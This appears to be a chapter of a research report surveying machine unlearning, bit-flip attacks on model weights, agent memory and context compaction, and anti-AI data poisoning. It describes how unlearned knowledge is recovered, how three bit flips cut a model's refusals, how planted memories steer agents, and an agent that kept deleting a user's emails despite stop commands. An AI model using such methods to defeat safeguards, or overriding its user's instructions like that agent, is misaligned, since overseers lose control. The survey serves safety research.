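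One set of experiments tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3: gradient ascent with a retaining term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For every method, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If a model originally scored 64% on questions with four options, 88% of that is about 56%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have regained 31 of its original 39 points above chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

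If retraining recovers the knowledge, it was still in the model, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it was gone, because a different retraining might have recovered it. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them, and those were harder to recover than facts from pretraining. Experiments that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

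Supposedly erased knowledge can sometimes be recovered without retraining the model. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) found that simply rewording questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Outsiders can still use these methods when a company prevents them from retraining the model by keeping its weights private. Doshi and Stickland also restored nearly all of the original performance by training on unrelated data, much as O'Brien and colleagues undid circuit breaking by training on Wikipedia text.

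Whether suppression is enough depends on its purpose. Ren and colleagues point out that data-protection law may require real removal, while suppressing the output may be enough to keep users from getting harmful knowledge. The argument for relying on suppression to block harmful knowledge is much weaker once anyone can download the weights.

### Claims of greater robustness in 2026

Two papers from 2026 offer explanations of why knowledge returns so easily, and each proposes a remedy. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the directions in which a model's internal activity varies as it reads the unwanted text. A few directions account for most of the variation, and many different pieces of text share them. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activity along these dominant directions, which retraining can quickly reverse. Under a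 simplified theory of training, the share of a change that retraining reverses is approximately:

R = 1 − exp(−c × v × T)

where v is the variance along the direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Take one direction with 100 times the variance of another. When retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 2.3% along the second. Ten times as much retraining would reverse practically all of the first change but only about 21% of the second.

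Xiao and colleagues therefore designed minor component unlearning (MCU), which leaves the dominant directions out when it calculates what to change. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's method, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It worked best on top of two existing techniques: MLP Breaking, which makes the layers respond differently to unwanted text, and CIR, which strips the most common patterns from each update. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after unlearning and then after retraining:

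| Questions about | Original model | RMU | MLP Breaking and CIR | The same with MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 57.6 | 28.7, then 54.6 | 20.2, then 37.2 | 25.9, then 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 26.7, then 49.8 | 22.1, then 29.7 | 22.8, then 26.4 |
| Dates of events | 68.4 | 33.0, then 64.3 | 32.7, then 39.4 | 25.9, then 30.9 |

Random guessing would give about 25% on four-option questions, so the scores with MCU stayed fairly close to chance after retraining. General ability dropped only slightly. The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU, and the three models in the last column scored between 63.8% and 64.7%, while RMU lowered the score to between 45.5% and 56.8%. Xiao and colleagues found similar benefits in models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They left to future work whether clever prompts could bring the knowledge out, or whether it would return after quantization, a common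 way of storing weights with fewer bits.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, attribute the fragility of unlearning to "spurious suppressors". They argue that unlearning leaves the weights that produce an unwanted answer mostly intact and trains previously inactive ones to block it, and that further training easily disrupts this blocking. Their method, FDCU, estimates whether each weight helps to produce the unwanted answer and strongly limits changes to the weights that don't. It also protects weights that matter for general knowledge.

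To test the unlearning method, researchers retrained the model on a random 20% of the material it had unlearned. The scores of a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights rose from 30.9% to 31.5% on biology questions and from 29.8% to 31.0% on questions about cyberattacks. When plain gradient ascent was used for the unlearning instead, retraining raised the scores from 36.7% to 42.3% on biology and from 37.4% to 45.1% on cyberattacks.

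But CIR did nearly as well in the same test. Its score on cyberattacks rose by only 0.2 points, from 31.3% to 31.5%, whereas in Xiao and colleagues' experiment the score rose by 17 points after CIR with MLP Breaking. The difference in tests is one possible reason, though the models and training details also differed. A small rise after retraining may therefore be due as much to weak retraining as to effective unlearning. Xiao and colleagues' retraining used at most a few hundred questions per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 305 million tokens. The 2026 methods seem to resist light retraining better than RMU does, but these results don't show that they can match filtering against a determined attacker.

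### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

Another approach is to discard the old weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) did this with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions. The first experiment tested whether perfect unlearned behaviour would be enough.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another of the same design on only the English. The English-only model represents the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a third model, with random initial weights, to copy the same predictions. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned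 it quickly, but the third model was about as slow as the English-only model. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division.

Two models can give nearly the same answers and still differ in how fast they regain a skill, so testing a model's answers alone cannot prove that unlearning has removed something.

A developer who already had a clean model to copy wouldn't need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues instead used a model that had been through ordinary unlearning as the teacher. The student learned the behaviour the teacher still showed but missed most of the capabilities that unlearning had only suppressed. Sometimes it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The student's robustness depended on how well unlearning had worked on the teacher. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU had only 62% accuracy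 on the skills it was supposed to keep and 6.8% on those it was supposed to lose, and its student was less robust. A teacher trained to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted material had 80% and 1.3%.

This fits the evidence on subliminal learning, where hidden traits passed most readily between models that came from the same original weights. A student initialized with random weights does not share that origin with its teacher.

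Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × β × random numbers

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains a small random amount. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which may be the greater advantage because labelling is where filters go wrong. If the same ratio held for the larger Olmo 3 model, which cost about $2.75 million to train, the repair would cost roughly $1.65 million to $2.2 million. That is far more than ordinary fine-tuning, but developers who already plan to distil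 a model would pay for much of it anyway.

The results were less clear on a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge of dangerous biology and cyberattacks. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between slower relearning and lost performance. The team suspects that it repaired the model too little, because it only had enough computing power to distil on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus. Developers have enough computing power to test this by distilling on more text.

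### Giving the knowledge a place of its own

Developers can try to make knowledge easier to delete by confining it to a known part of the model during training. This approach is called gradient routing, and *Beyond Data Filtering* improves on it with selective gradient masking (SGTM). The researchers reserved some of the weights in each layer for the unwanted subject, which was biology in one experiment. Text that a classifier had labelled as biology changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other text, the researchers switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model would learn to work without them. They trained on the remaining text normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

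Knowledge from biology text that the classifier misses tends to collect in the reserved weights too, because they already predict biology well and unlabelled biology text changes them more than the rest. The team measured how much leaked into the other weights in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the other weights retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 0.7% of the amount missed. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

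For the biology experiment, *Beyond Data Filtering* used a model with 254 million weights and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, of which 3.7%, or about 137 million tokens, came from articles labelled as biology. The team then fine-tuned on biology until each model was as good at it as one trained normally:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed | Compared with biology in the corpus |
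|---|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million | 10% |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

A model treated with SGTM had to train on about two-thirds as much biology text as the original corpus contained, as if it were learning much of the subject from scratch. SGTM preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did, but it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

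These models are very small, and Wikipedia biology is only a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The team measured loss because the models are too weak for tests of dangerous ability. The team also expects SGTM, like filtering, to be less effective when someone puts the missing information in the prompt.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to larger models with a method called GRAM, tested on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. In one experiment, an 800-million-weight model learned from web text, code and scientific papers, plus four subjects a developer might want to separate: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Like filtering, the separation became more effective as the models grew. With this method, a developer could decide which users get which subjects without training a new model for each.

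*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to reinforcement learning, in models with 135 million and 8 billion weights. Each model has two small add-ons, one of which is meant for removal. When the training software detects unwanted behaviour, it updates only that add-on, at twice the usual strength to keep the overall pressure on the model the same. This depends on recognising the unwanted behaviour during training, which may be harder than recognising an article about biology.

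All of these methods need access to training from early on, so they can't help with a model that someone else has already trained and published.

### Flipping bits at random and by choice

Researchers who study hardware faults change individual bits, the ones and zeros that make up each stored weight, to see how little it takes to break a model. Cosmic radiation, faulty hardware or an attack can cause the same errors.

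In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) randomly flipped bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. Each eligible bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of being flipped, which is roughly 200,000 flips per trial, estimated from the model's published design. The model's perplexity stayed below 100, their threshold for catastrophic failure, in 474 of 500 trials. It failed in the other 26, once with a perplexity of 6,442. When Liu and Chen traced some of these failures, they found single bits that could ruin the model if flipped.

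An attacker who chooses which bits to flip needs far fewer flips. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) flipped 50 bits in a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, or about one in every 1.3 billion bits. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 65.7% to 7.6%. Its writing still looked normal, and another language model's rating of its naturalness fell only from 66.0 to 61.1 out of 100. In an earlier attack that they cite, three flips cut a similar model's MMLU score from 67% to zero, but that model wrote obvious nonsense.

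Flipping a single well-chosen bit can badly damage a language model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, tested individual bits chosen by five search procedures, 64 per procedure for each model. With the most damaging procedure, 61 of the 64 bits in Llama-2-7B each raised perplexity from about 8 to at least 1,000 when flipped, and 48 did so in Mistral-7B. The same procedure found no such bit in Gemma-2-2B, though another found three. Some of the damaged models gave the same output, such as a blank line, to most questions.

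Newer models are also vulnerable. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) cites earlier work in which a single bit flip severely damaged models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The paper's own attack used fewer than 50 flips to change a model's answers to selected questions while leaving most other answers unchanged.

Damage can also make a model more likely to do harm. Xu and colleagues describe an attack in which three flips cut Llama-2-7B's refusal rate by 86%, while the model kept 98% of its accuracy on ordinary tasks. Corrupting a system's weights to make it safer might therefore disable its safeguards before its abilities.

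All of these attacks require access to the machine. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan assume the attacker can use the same computer as the model, and Xu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the weights and a device without error-correcting memory. Wang and colleagues changed the bits in software and did not examine whether this is possible in real hardware. Bit flips are a threat for developers to guard against, but they are of little use as a safety measure because developers can already delete the weights or cut the power.

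### Why a few numbers matter so much

A model with billions of weights can gradually lose most of them without much effect, and it can usually do without any single one. When changing one weight breaks the model, the cause is a very wrong value in a place where the model amplifies the error.

The effect of flipping a bit depends on its position, just as changing the first digit of a price matters more than changing the last. In the 8-bit format that several of these studies used, a flip can change a weight by as little as 1 unit or as much as 128. The model multiplies each weight by an incoming signal, and a few signals are far stronger than the rest. In the layer that Liu and Chen examined, one signal reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. An error in a weight that multiplies the strong signal therefore changes the layer's output at least 30 times as much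 as the same error would with most nearby signals. Later layers use this wrong output and can spread the error through the whole answer.

The number format also affects how much damage a flipped bit can do. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan explain that an 8-bit whole number always stays within a fixed range, but flipping one bit in a common floating-point format, which stores numbers in a form like scientific notation, can produce an infinite value. Wang and colleagues suspect that differences in unusually strong signals partly explain why Gemma-2-2B was harder to damage, but they haven't tested this.

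Liu and Chen used the explanation to build a defence. They mix each layer's signals before the multiplication and adjust the weights to compensate, so the result is the same apart from rounding. If a model spread a signal of 6 evenly over 768 channels, the width of OPT-125M, each would carry 6 ÷ √768, or about 0.22, which is close to an ordinary signal. Their actual method mixes strong signals more thoroughly than weak ones. They saw no catastrophic failures in 1,000 random trials per model. On four larger models, the defence added less than 0.6% to storage and slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14%. The fragility therefore depends at least partly on how developers store and arrange the weights.

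### Loading a clean copy

Bit flips affect the copy of the weights in the computer's working memory. If the file on disk is intact, restarting the model from that file undoes all the damage. Wang and colleagues restored the original weights before every single-bit test, and Xu and colleagues restored them after each simulated attack in their search.

A developer has to notice the damage before repairing it. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a fluent model that has become bad at arithmetic might stay in service for some time. Regularly checking the weights against a stored checksum would reveal the change, though this takes some computation. A checksum is a short code calculated from the weights that almost certainly changes if any bit does. If nobody notices damage during training, it is harder to undo because each new checkpoint includes it.

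### Wrecking a copy and removing a subject

Removing a subject from a model is harder than wrecking the model, which almost any sufficiently large error will do. The removal has to change the answers to one set of questions, leave millions of others alone, and keep later training from restoring the old answers. RMU illustrates how hard it is to do all three at once. In Xiao and colleagues' biology test, it lowered the model's MMLU score by nearly 20 points, and retraining still brought back more than half of the lost biology score.

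Saved checkpoints make both damage and unlearning easy to reverse. A clean copy can replace a damaged model, and a copy from before the unlearning still contains all the unwanted knowledge. Even a perfect unlearning method would therefore achieve little while other people have older copies. Removing a subject can still be worthwhile when the weights are private, because users can reach only the copy that the developer chooses to run.

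## Experiments and incidents involving the memory of AI agents

An operator can edit or delete an agent's notes without changing the model, which makes them much easier to erase than anything in its weights and convenient to intervene on in a running system. Some evidence favours keeping memory short, since agents with a long record of harmless work make some unsafe mistakes that agents without one don't. But memory can also hold the instruction that restrains an agent. In February 2026, an agent apparently lost such an instruction when its context was shortened, and began deleting its user's email.

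### How an agent writes, finds and loses its notes

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* groups agents' memory systems by how they choose what to store. Some follow fixed rules, some let the language model decide as it works, and others use the results of past tasks to learn what is worth storing. Many then summarise their entries or merge similar ones to save space.

When a new request arrives, the system searches the store for entries that resemble it and copies only the best matches into the model's context window. An entry can therefore remain in the store but have no effect because newer entries outrank it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting".

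Deleted data can also remain in storage. Many agents keep their memory in a vector database, which stores each text with a list of numbers representing its meaning. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) reports that these databases often only mark an entry as deleted and keep the data until a resource-intensive clean-up.

An agent's notes are far easier to correct than a model's weights. Suppose a customer tells an agent that she has moved to Leeds. If the agent saves this as a line in its notes, the operator can correct it later. If the developer instead fine-tuned the model on the conversation, the model could recall the fact without searching for it, but removing the fact would require unlearning, with all its problems.

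### The case for a short memory

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) makes an early argument for controlling agents' memories. Episodic memory is memory of events one took part in, such as a trip to Paris, rather than of facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. DeChant thinks it would make agents better at planning, and more dangerous for some of the same reasons. An agent that deceives people over several weeks has to remember what it did and what it told them. An agent that remembers past safety checks could learn when they usually happen. Agents might also reveal private information or draw the wrong lesson from an event. In DeChant's example, a household robot sees its owner fetch sugar from the neighbour's flat and later walks in to get some itself, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked first.

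These were mostly predictions, but DeChant cites one experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure in a simulation, deceived people about three times as often with a scratchpad for its reasoning as without one. A scratchpad used within one task is a very crude form of memory, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of notes kept for months.

The more original part of the argument is that an overseer can withhold an agent's own history more effectively than general knowledge. An agent with internet access can look up most subjects that its developer left out of the training data, but its history isn't published anywhere, so it can't look that up if the overseer controls the only record. This fits the earlier distinction between scientific knowledge, which a capable system might work out, and arbitrary facts, which it can't. The overseer's control won't be perfect, though, because an agent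 could learn something about its past from traces of its work, such as the dates on its files or the emails it sent.

Long conversations can cause safety problems even when an agent keeps no notes. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models' refusal rates shifted by 30% to 70% once the context passed 100,000 tokens. A shift can go in either direction, so the figure is better evidence that refusals become unstable than that they steadily disappear.

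Microsoft had already limited conversations for this reason in February 2023, after its new Bing chatbot gave some testers bizarre and hostile replies in long sessions. The company said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It capped each conversation at five turns, each consisting of one question and one answer, and each user at 50 turns a day. It began relaxing the limits within days. Such a cap is easy to impose because every new session starts without the earlier conversation and the model stays the same, but it is much less suitable for an agent whose job takes eight hours.

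### Risk that grows with the notes

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, tested whether ordinary notes make an agent less safe over time when nobody is attacking it. They ran agents with and without a memory through a mailbox of 1,867 emails from Enron, an American energy company, covering the months before its collapse, and counted their mistakes. Mistakes accumulated in both cases, partly because the emails became more sensitive.

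The team therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. They let an agent process 200 messages, saved a copy of its memory, and asked it 40 questions without letting it store anything new. They repeated this after every further 200 messages. They used Enron mailboxes and two invented settings, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 messages each. They compared eight memory designs with an agent that had no memory.

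They counted a violation as memory-induced only if it met three conditions:

- A language model acting as judge found the reply unsafe, for example because it leaked private information or promised something the agent had no authority to promise.
- The same agent without memory gave a safe reply to the same question.
- The unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved from memory.

In the two invented settings, designs that searched widely through old material reached rates of about 0.3 to 0.5, or 12 to 20 of the 40 questions. A design that kept only recent messages mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but also rose as memory grew. Most of the increase remained after shuffling the messages, so the increase depended more on what the memory contained than on the order in which the agent read the messages.

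This can happen without any single step going obviously wrong. In one example, an agent had stored two emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving a colleague £25,000. It summarised them as payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent replied, "You will receive £20,000", a claim that appeared in neither email.

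The rates overstate how often this would happen in practice, because the team chose questions on which at least one design had already failed in a trial run. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates, with the same upward trend. The judge was also too strict. When people checked 855 pairs of replies, they confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had attributed to memory, and just 29% of those in the registrar's office. They found no violations that the judge had missed.

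Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise the rates equally at every memory size, so they can't produce a false upward trend. That is plausible for most of the errors, but the judge sometimes mistook a user's own details for someone else's, and a fuller memory might make that mistake more common.

Another experiment used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer with access to files and commands, and a similar system called SecLaw. The researchers put unique fake passwords in the agents' files and counted a violation whenever one turned up in an answer, a saved file or a log, so they didn't need a judge. They gave the agents 20 software tasks, with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, routine work in memory.

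Violations increased with the amount of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a violation rate of 0.10 on OpenClaw (two of 20 tasks) and 0.30 on SecLaw (six of 20). No agent pointed out the problem. The exact rates are uncertain with so few tasks, but the consistent direction is better evidence than the judge's scores. The increase also took little memory, since 20,000 tokens would fill only 2% of a million-token context window.

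This supports being selective about memory, not necessarily wiping it. The team also built a monitor that checks the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97.0% of the memory-induced violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the registrar's office, but its combined scores imply that only about 54% and 40% of its warnings, respectively, were correct. The system could respond to a warning by dropping the suspicious notes, answering without memory or asking for verification, so a false alarm would usually make the agent somewhat less useful or slower.

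### When a summary leaves out the rule

Shortening an agent's context can remove a safeguard. Long tasks eventually fill the context window, so many systems use compaction, in which a language model summarizes the conversation so far and the summary replaces the original. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, both rely on it. After compaction, the agent loses anything from the earlier conversation that the summary leaves out.

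Summaries often fail to preserve rules. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether compaction preserves users' standing instructions to an agent, such as not acting without permission. No compaction method kept more than 28.6% of the instructions taken from real coding sessions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such failures, reports that the average across all the first paper's tests was 17%.

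*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found smaller losses. Of three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. About a third of the rules therefore survived ten rounds, compared with fewer than 2% if every compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules. This suggests that a rule that gets into the first summary is fairly likely to stay in later ones.

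The agents' scores on their tasks barely changed, which makes the loss hard to notice. In real sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build. This is probably because the agent can't continue the work without the description, whereas a prohibition makes no difference until the agent is about to break it.

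An agent may also neglect a rule that is still in its context, because models make less use of material in the middle of a long text. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this dilution from deletion by compaction. Shortening the context should help with dilution, but doing so by summary can delete the rule.

A developer can avoid this dilemma by copying the rules separately and restoring them after each compaction. This preserved most of the rules in the tests in *Lost in Context Compaction*. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found no consistent benefit from saving the entire old conversation to a file, perhaps because an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to look for it. Another option is to replace old tool results with short placeholders and leave the rest of the conversation unchanged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment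 in which agents using placeholders solved as many software problems as agents using summaries, at lower cost. The review concludes that rewriting the conversation, more than shortening it, causes the loss of rules.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta, described such a loss in posts reproduced by Willison (2026). She had asked OpenClaw to look through her inbox and propose emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during that process.

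The agent began running commands to delete old emails in bulk. A screenshot shows that Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, told it to stop at 6:02 and repeated this in capitals at 6:03, while the commands continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

Yue herself named compaction as the cause. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that she reported this and that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. Her explanation is still plausible, because *Lost in Context Compaction* describes a very similar case in which the summary left out the instruction to wait and described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval.

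Yue sent the messages telling the agent to stop after compaction, so compaction doesn't explain why the agent didn't act on them. They may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the agent may have read them and carried on. In either case, a limit outside the model would have been safer than an instruction in its context. An agent with read-only access to an email account can't delete anything, even if it forgets its instructions. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend this kind of separation, in which the model proposes actions and other software decides whether to allow them.

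### When the notes are wrong

Corrupted memory tends to make an agent act wrongly rather than stop. The memory system itself can cause the corruption. For example, it may condense a customer's claim to be entitled to a refund into "customer is entitled to a refund", losing the fact that only the customer said so. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calls this "authority collapse" and cites an experiment that found it in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each entry with how much authority it carried eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

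Outdated notes also measurably harm agents' performance. The same review cites an experiment in which some facts were later reversed. Agents that only added notes did worse than agents with no memory, while those that revoked contradicted entries stayed accurate. An overseer who wiped the memory of an agent that only added notes would improve its work in such a case.

Outsiders can deliberately corrupt an agent's memory because agents save material from web pages, emails and documents. Kasneci and Kasneci review experiments in which planted entries changed an agent's later behavior, including in new sessions. They warn that memory can become "silently authoritative", with the agent treating a passing remark as established knowledge. They add that these experiments don't show how common the problem is in deployed systems.

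Commercial agents seem to store material that their users never meant them to keep. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave invented personal details to five popular services. Microsoft's Copilot stored 39.8% of the details when they came up in ordinary conversation, and 65.1% when they appeared in pasted text worded as something to remember. The study measured what the services stored, not how they used it afterwards, but an agent can only act on a planted note if it has saved it.

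Corrupting an agent's memory is therefore a poor way to stop it. The agent keeps its abilities and permissions, and the operator is less able to predict how it will use them.

### Does clearing memory stop an agent?

Consider an agent that converts 1,000 documents to a new format at a rate of one a minute. It notes each finished document in a file and saves the converted version in a folder. Ordinary software starts a new session with the original request whenever a session ends before the job is done. After 620 documents, an overseer wants the agent to stop and begins deleting its memory:

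| What the overseer does | What happens next | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clears the context | A new session reads the notes and carries on | About a minute, to repeat one document |
| Clears the context and the notes | A new session compares the two folders and carries on | The time needed to compare them |
| Clears the context, the notes and the converted documents | A new session starts again from the first document | 620 minutes |
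| Shuts down the agent while a second copy shares the work | The second copy converts the remaining 380 documents alone | 190 minutes |
| Shuts down every copy and the software that restarts them | The work stops | Until someone restarts it |

In the fourth row, two copies working together would have needed another 190 minutes, while one copy alone needs 380. Clearing the first copy's memory without shutting it down would delay the work even less.

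None of the deletions stops the agent, because it still has the request, the source documents and the ability to convert them. The same would be true of a more harmful task. Deleting the notes also doesn't undo what the agent has already done outside its memory, such as sending an email. And if the user had said during the first session to leave the contracts alone, the restarted agent might no longer have that instruction and might convert them too.

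Clearing memory works better when agents depend on information they can't find again, such as a password they received only once. It also requires the overseer to know everywhere the agents keep information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, had shared messages through a store that nobody had approved.

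Even an official delete button may leave something behind. Jarin and colleagues tested this in June and July 2026 with two invented users, who had about 83 personal details each, chosen to be unusual enough that an agent was unlikely to guess them. They deleted the chat history and all saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the details again. The table shows how often four of the services revealed a detail in answer to a direct question, after learning it in ordinary conversation:

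| Service | Chat history deleted, saved memories kept | Everything deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |

The fifth service, the companion chatbot Replika, still revealed 13.4% after deletion. The results varied with how the service learned the details. When the details came from pasted text, deletion cut Copilot's rate from 33.3% to 1.9%. Across all the tests, the average rate after deletion ranged from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT.

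Users also couldn't see everything they might want to delete. ChatGPT's visible list of memories contained 39.8% of the details, but direct questions showed that it had stored about 71%. Gemini and Copilot showed no list in that test. The audit covered only free accounts, and the companies may have changed their services since. An operator who runs an agent on its own storage can check the files directly, unlike customers of these services.

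### Rules for keeping memory

DeChant proposes four principles for agents' memories. People should be able to understand the memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and the agent should not be able to edit them. The last principle prevents an agent from changing the account of what it did to make its record look better. It conflicts with common practice, because Anthropic's memory tool lets the model edit and delete its own files, and compaction usually has the model rewrite its own history.

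A developer could resolve much of this conflict by giving the agent a short working memory that it can edit and the overseer a complete log that the agent can't change. The log would also address the important objection that erasing memory destroys evidence. DeChant points out that people will be unable to watch everything agents do, and will need the agents' records to find out what happened, explain it and check that nobody has misused the agents.

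Researchers have tested some of the more specific rules:

| Stage | Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Record where each entry came from and how much authority it has | Labels eliminated unauthorised actions caused by merged notes in one experiment |
| Keeping | Store standing instructions separately and restore them after compaction | This preserved most users' rules in tests |
| Keeping | Revoke entries that newer facts contradict | Accuracy held up where notes that only accumulated did worse than no memory |
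| Reviewing | Check retrieved notes before the agent uses them | A monitor caught at least 97% of violations in two invented settings, with many false alarms |
| Rolling back | Save dated copies and return to one from before the error | Technically simple for separate files, but the experiments described here did not test it |
| Deleting | Remove every copy, including those the user can't see | All five commercial services still revealed some details |

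Automatic deletion has had one large test on real business data. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at China Mobile that scores each memory for importance and lets low-scoring ones fade. The paper reports that, on records from the company's customer-service assistant, the system removed all the hazardous content and kept more than 70% of the valuable content. The company was testing its own system, so the result for hazardous content needs independent confirmation. The system may also have lost nearly 30% of the valuable content. An instruction that an agent rarely needs, such as one to ask before deleting anything, could easily receive a low score because the scores depend partly on how often a memory is used.

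The backup that lets an operator roll back a bad memory entry also preserves whatever a user has asked to delete, so the operator has to decide how long to keep old copies and who can restore them. Restoring a copy also removes good notes made after the backup and brings back any rule or permission the user has withdrawn since. A safer procedure would be to pause the agent, restore the memory and compare it with the current instructions before letting the agent act again.

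## What has happened outside the laboratory: poisoned websites, blocked crawlers and deletion orders

People outside AI companies have tried to use data against AI systems in three ways. Activists and artists publish poisoned text, code and images for developers to collect. Website owners block the programs that collect training data. In the United States, a regulator has ordered companies to destroy models built on wrongly obtained data. Poisoned pages have reached a public web archive and at least one released training corpus, but the main study of them didn't involve training a model, so their effect on models is unknown. Blocking has spread quickly, though developers have substitutes for much of the text they lose. Only the deletion orders target finished models, and they don't affect copies that other people have downloaded.

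### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates faulty text and code for AI developers' crawlers to collect. A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Futurism, a technology news site, reported the project's launch in January 2026. An insider had told The Register, another news site, that the project's members worked for major US AI companies.

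The founders write on their website that they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They write, "In response to this threat we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." They consider regulation insufficient because AI is already widely available. The insider argued that nobody can stop a technology that has spread around the world and said, "What's left is weapons." The founders ask website owners to pass the faulty material to crawlers through their own sites.

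A weakness of this argument is that if AI has spread too widely for governments to stop it, poisoning new training data can't stop it either, because models already in use run without their training data. Poisoning could at most damage later models, and a developer who noticed it could go back to text collected earlier.

Poison Fountain also depends on very few people. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts from 25 Reddit communities, found that Poison Fountain's developer had written 53.6% of the posts with a known author in the project's own forum. Across all 25 communities, the study identified 3,312 posts about actions against AI, and only 4.6% of those involved data poisoning.

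### From a trap page to a training corpus

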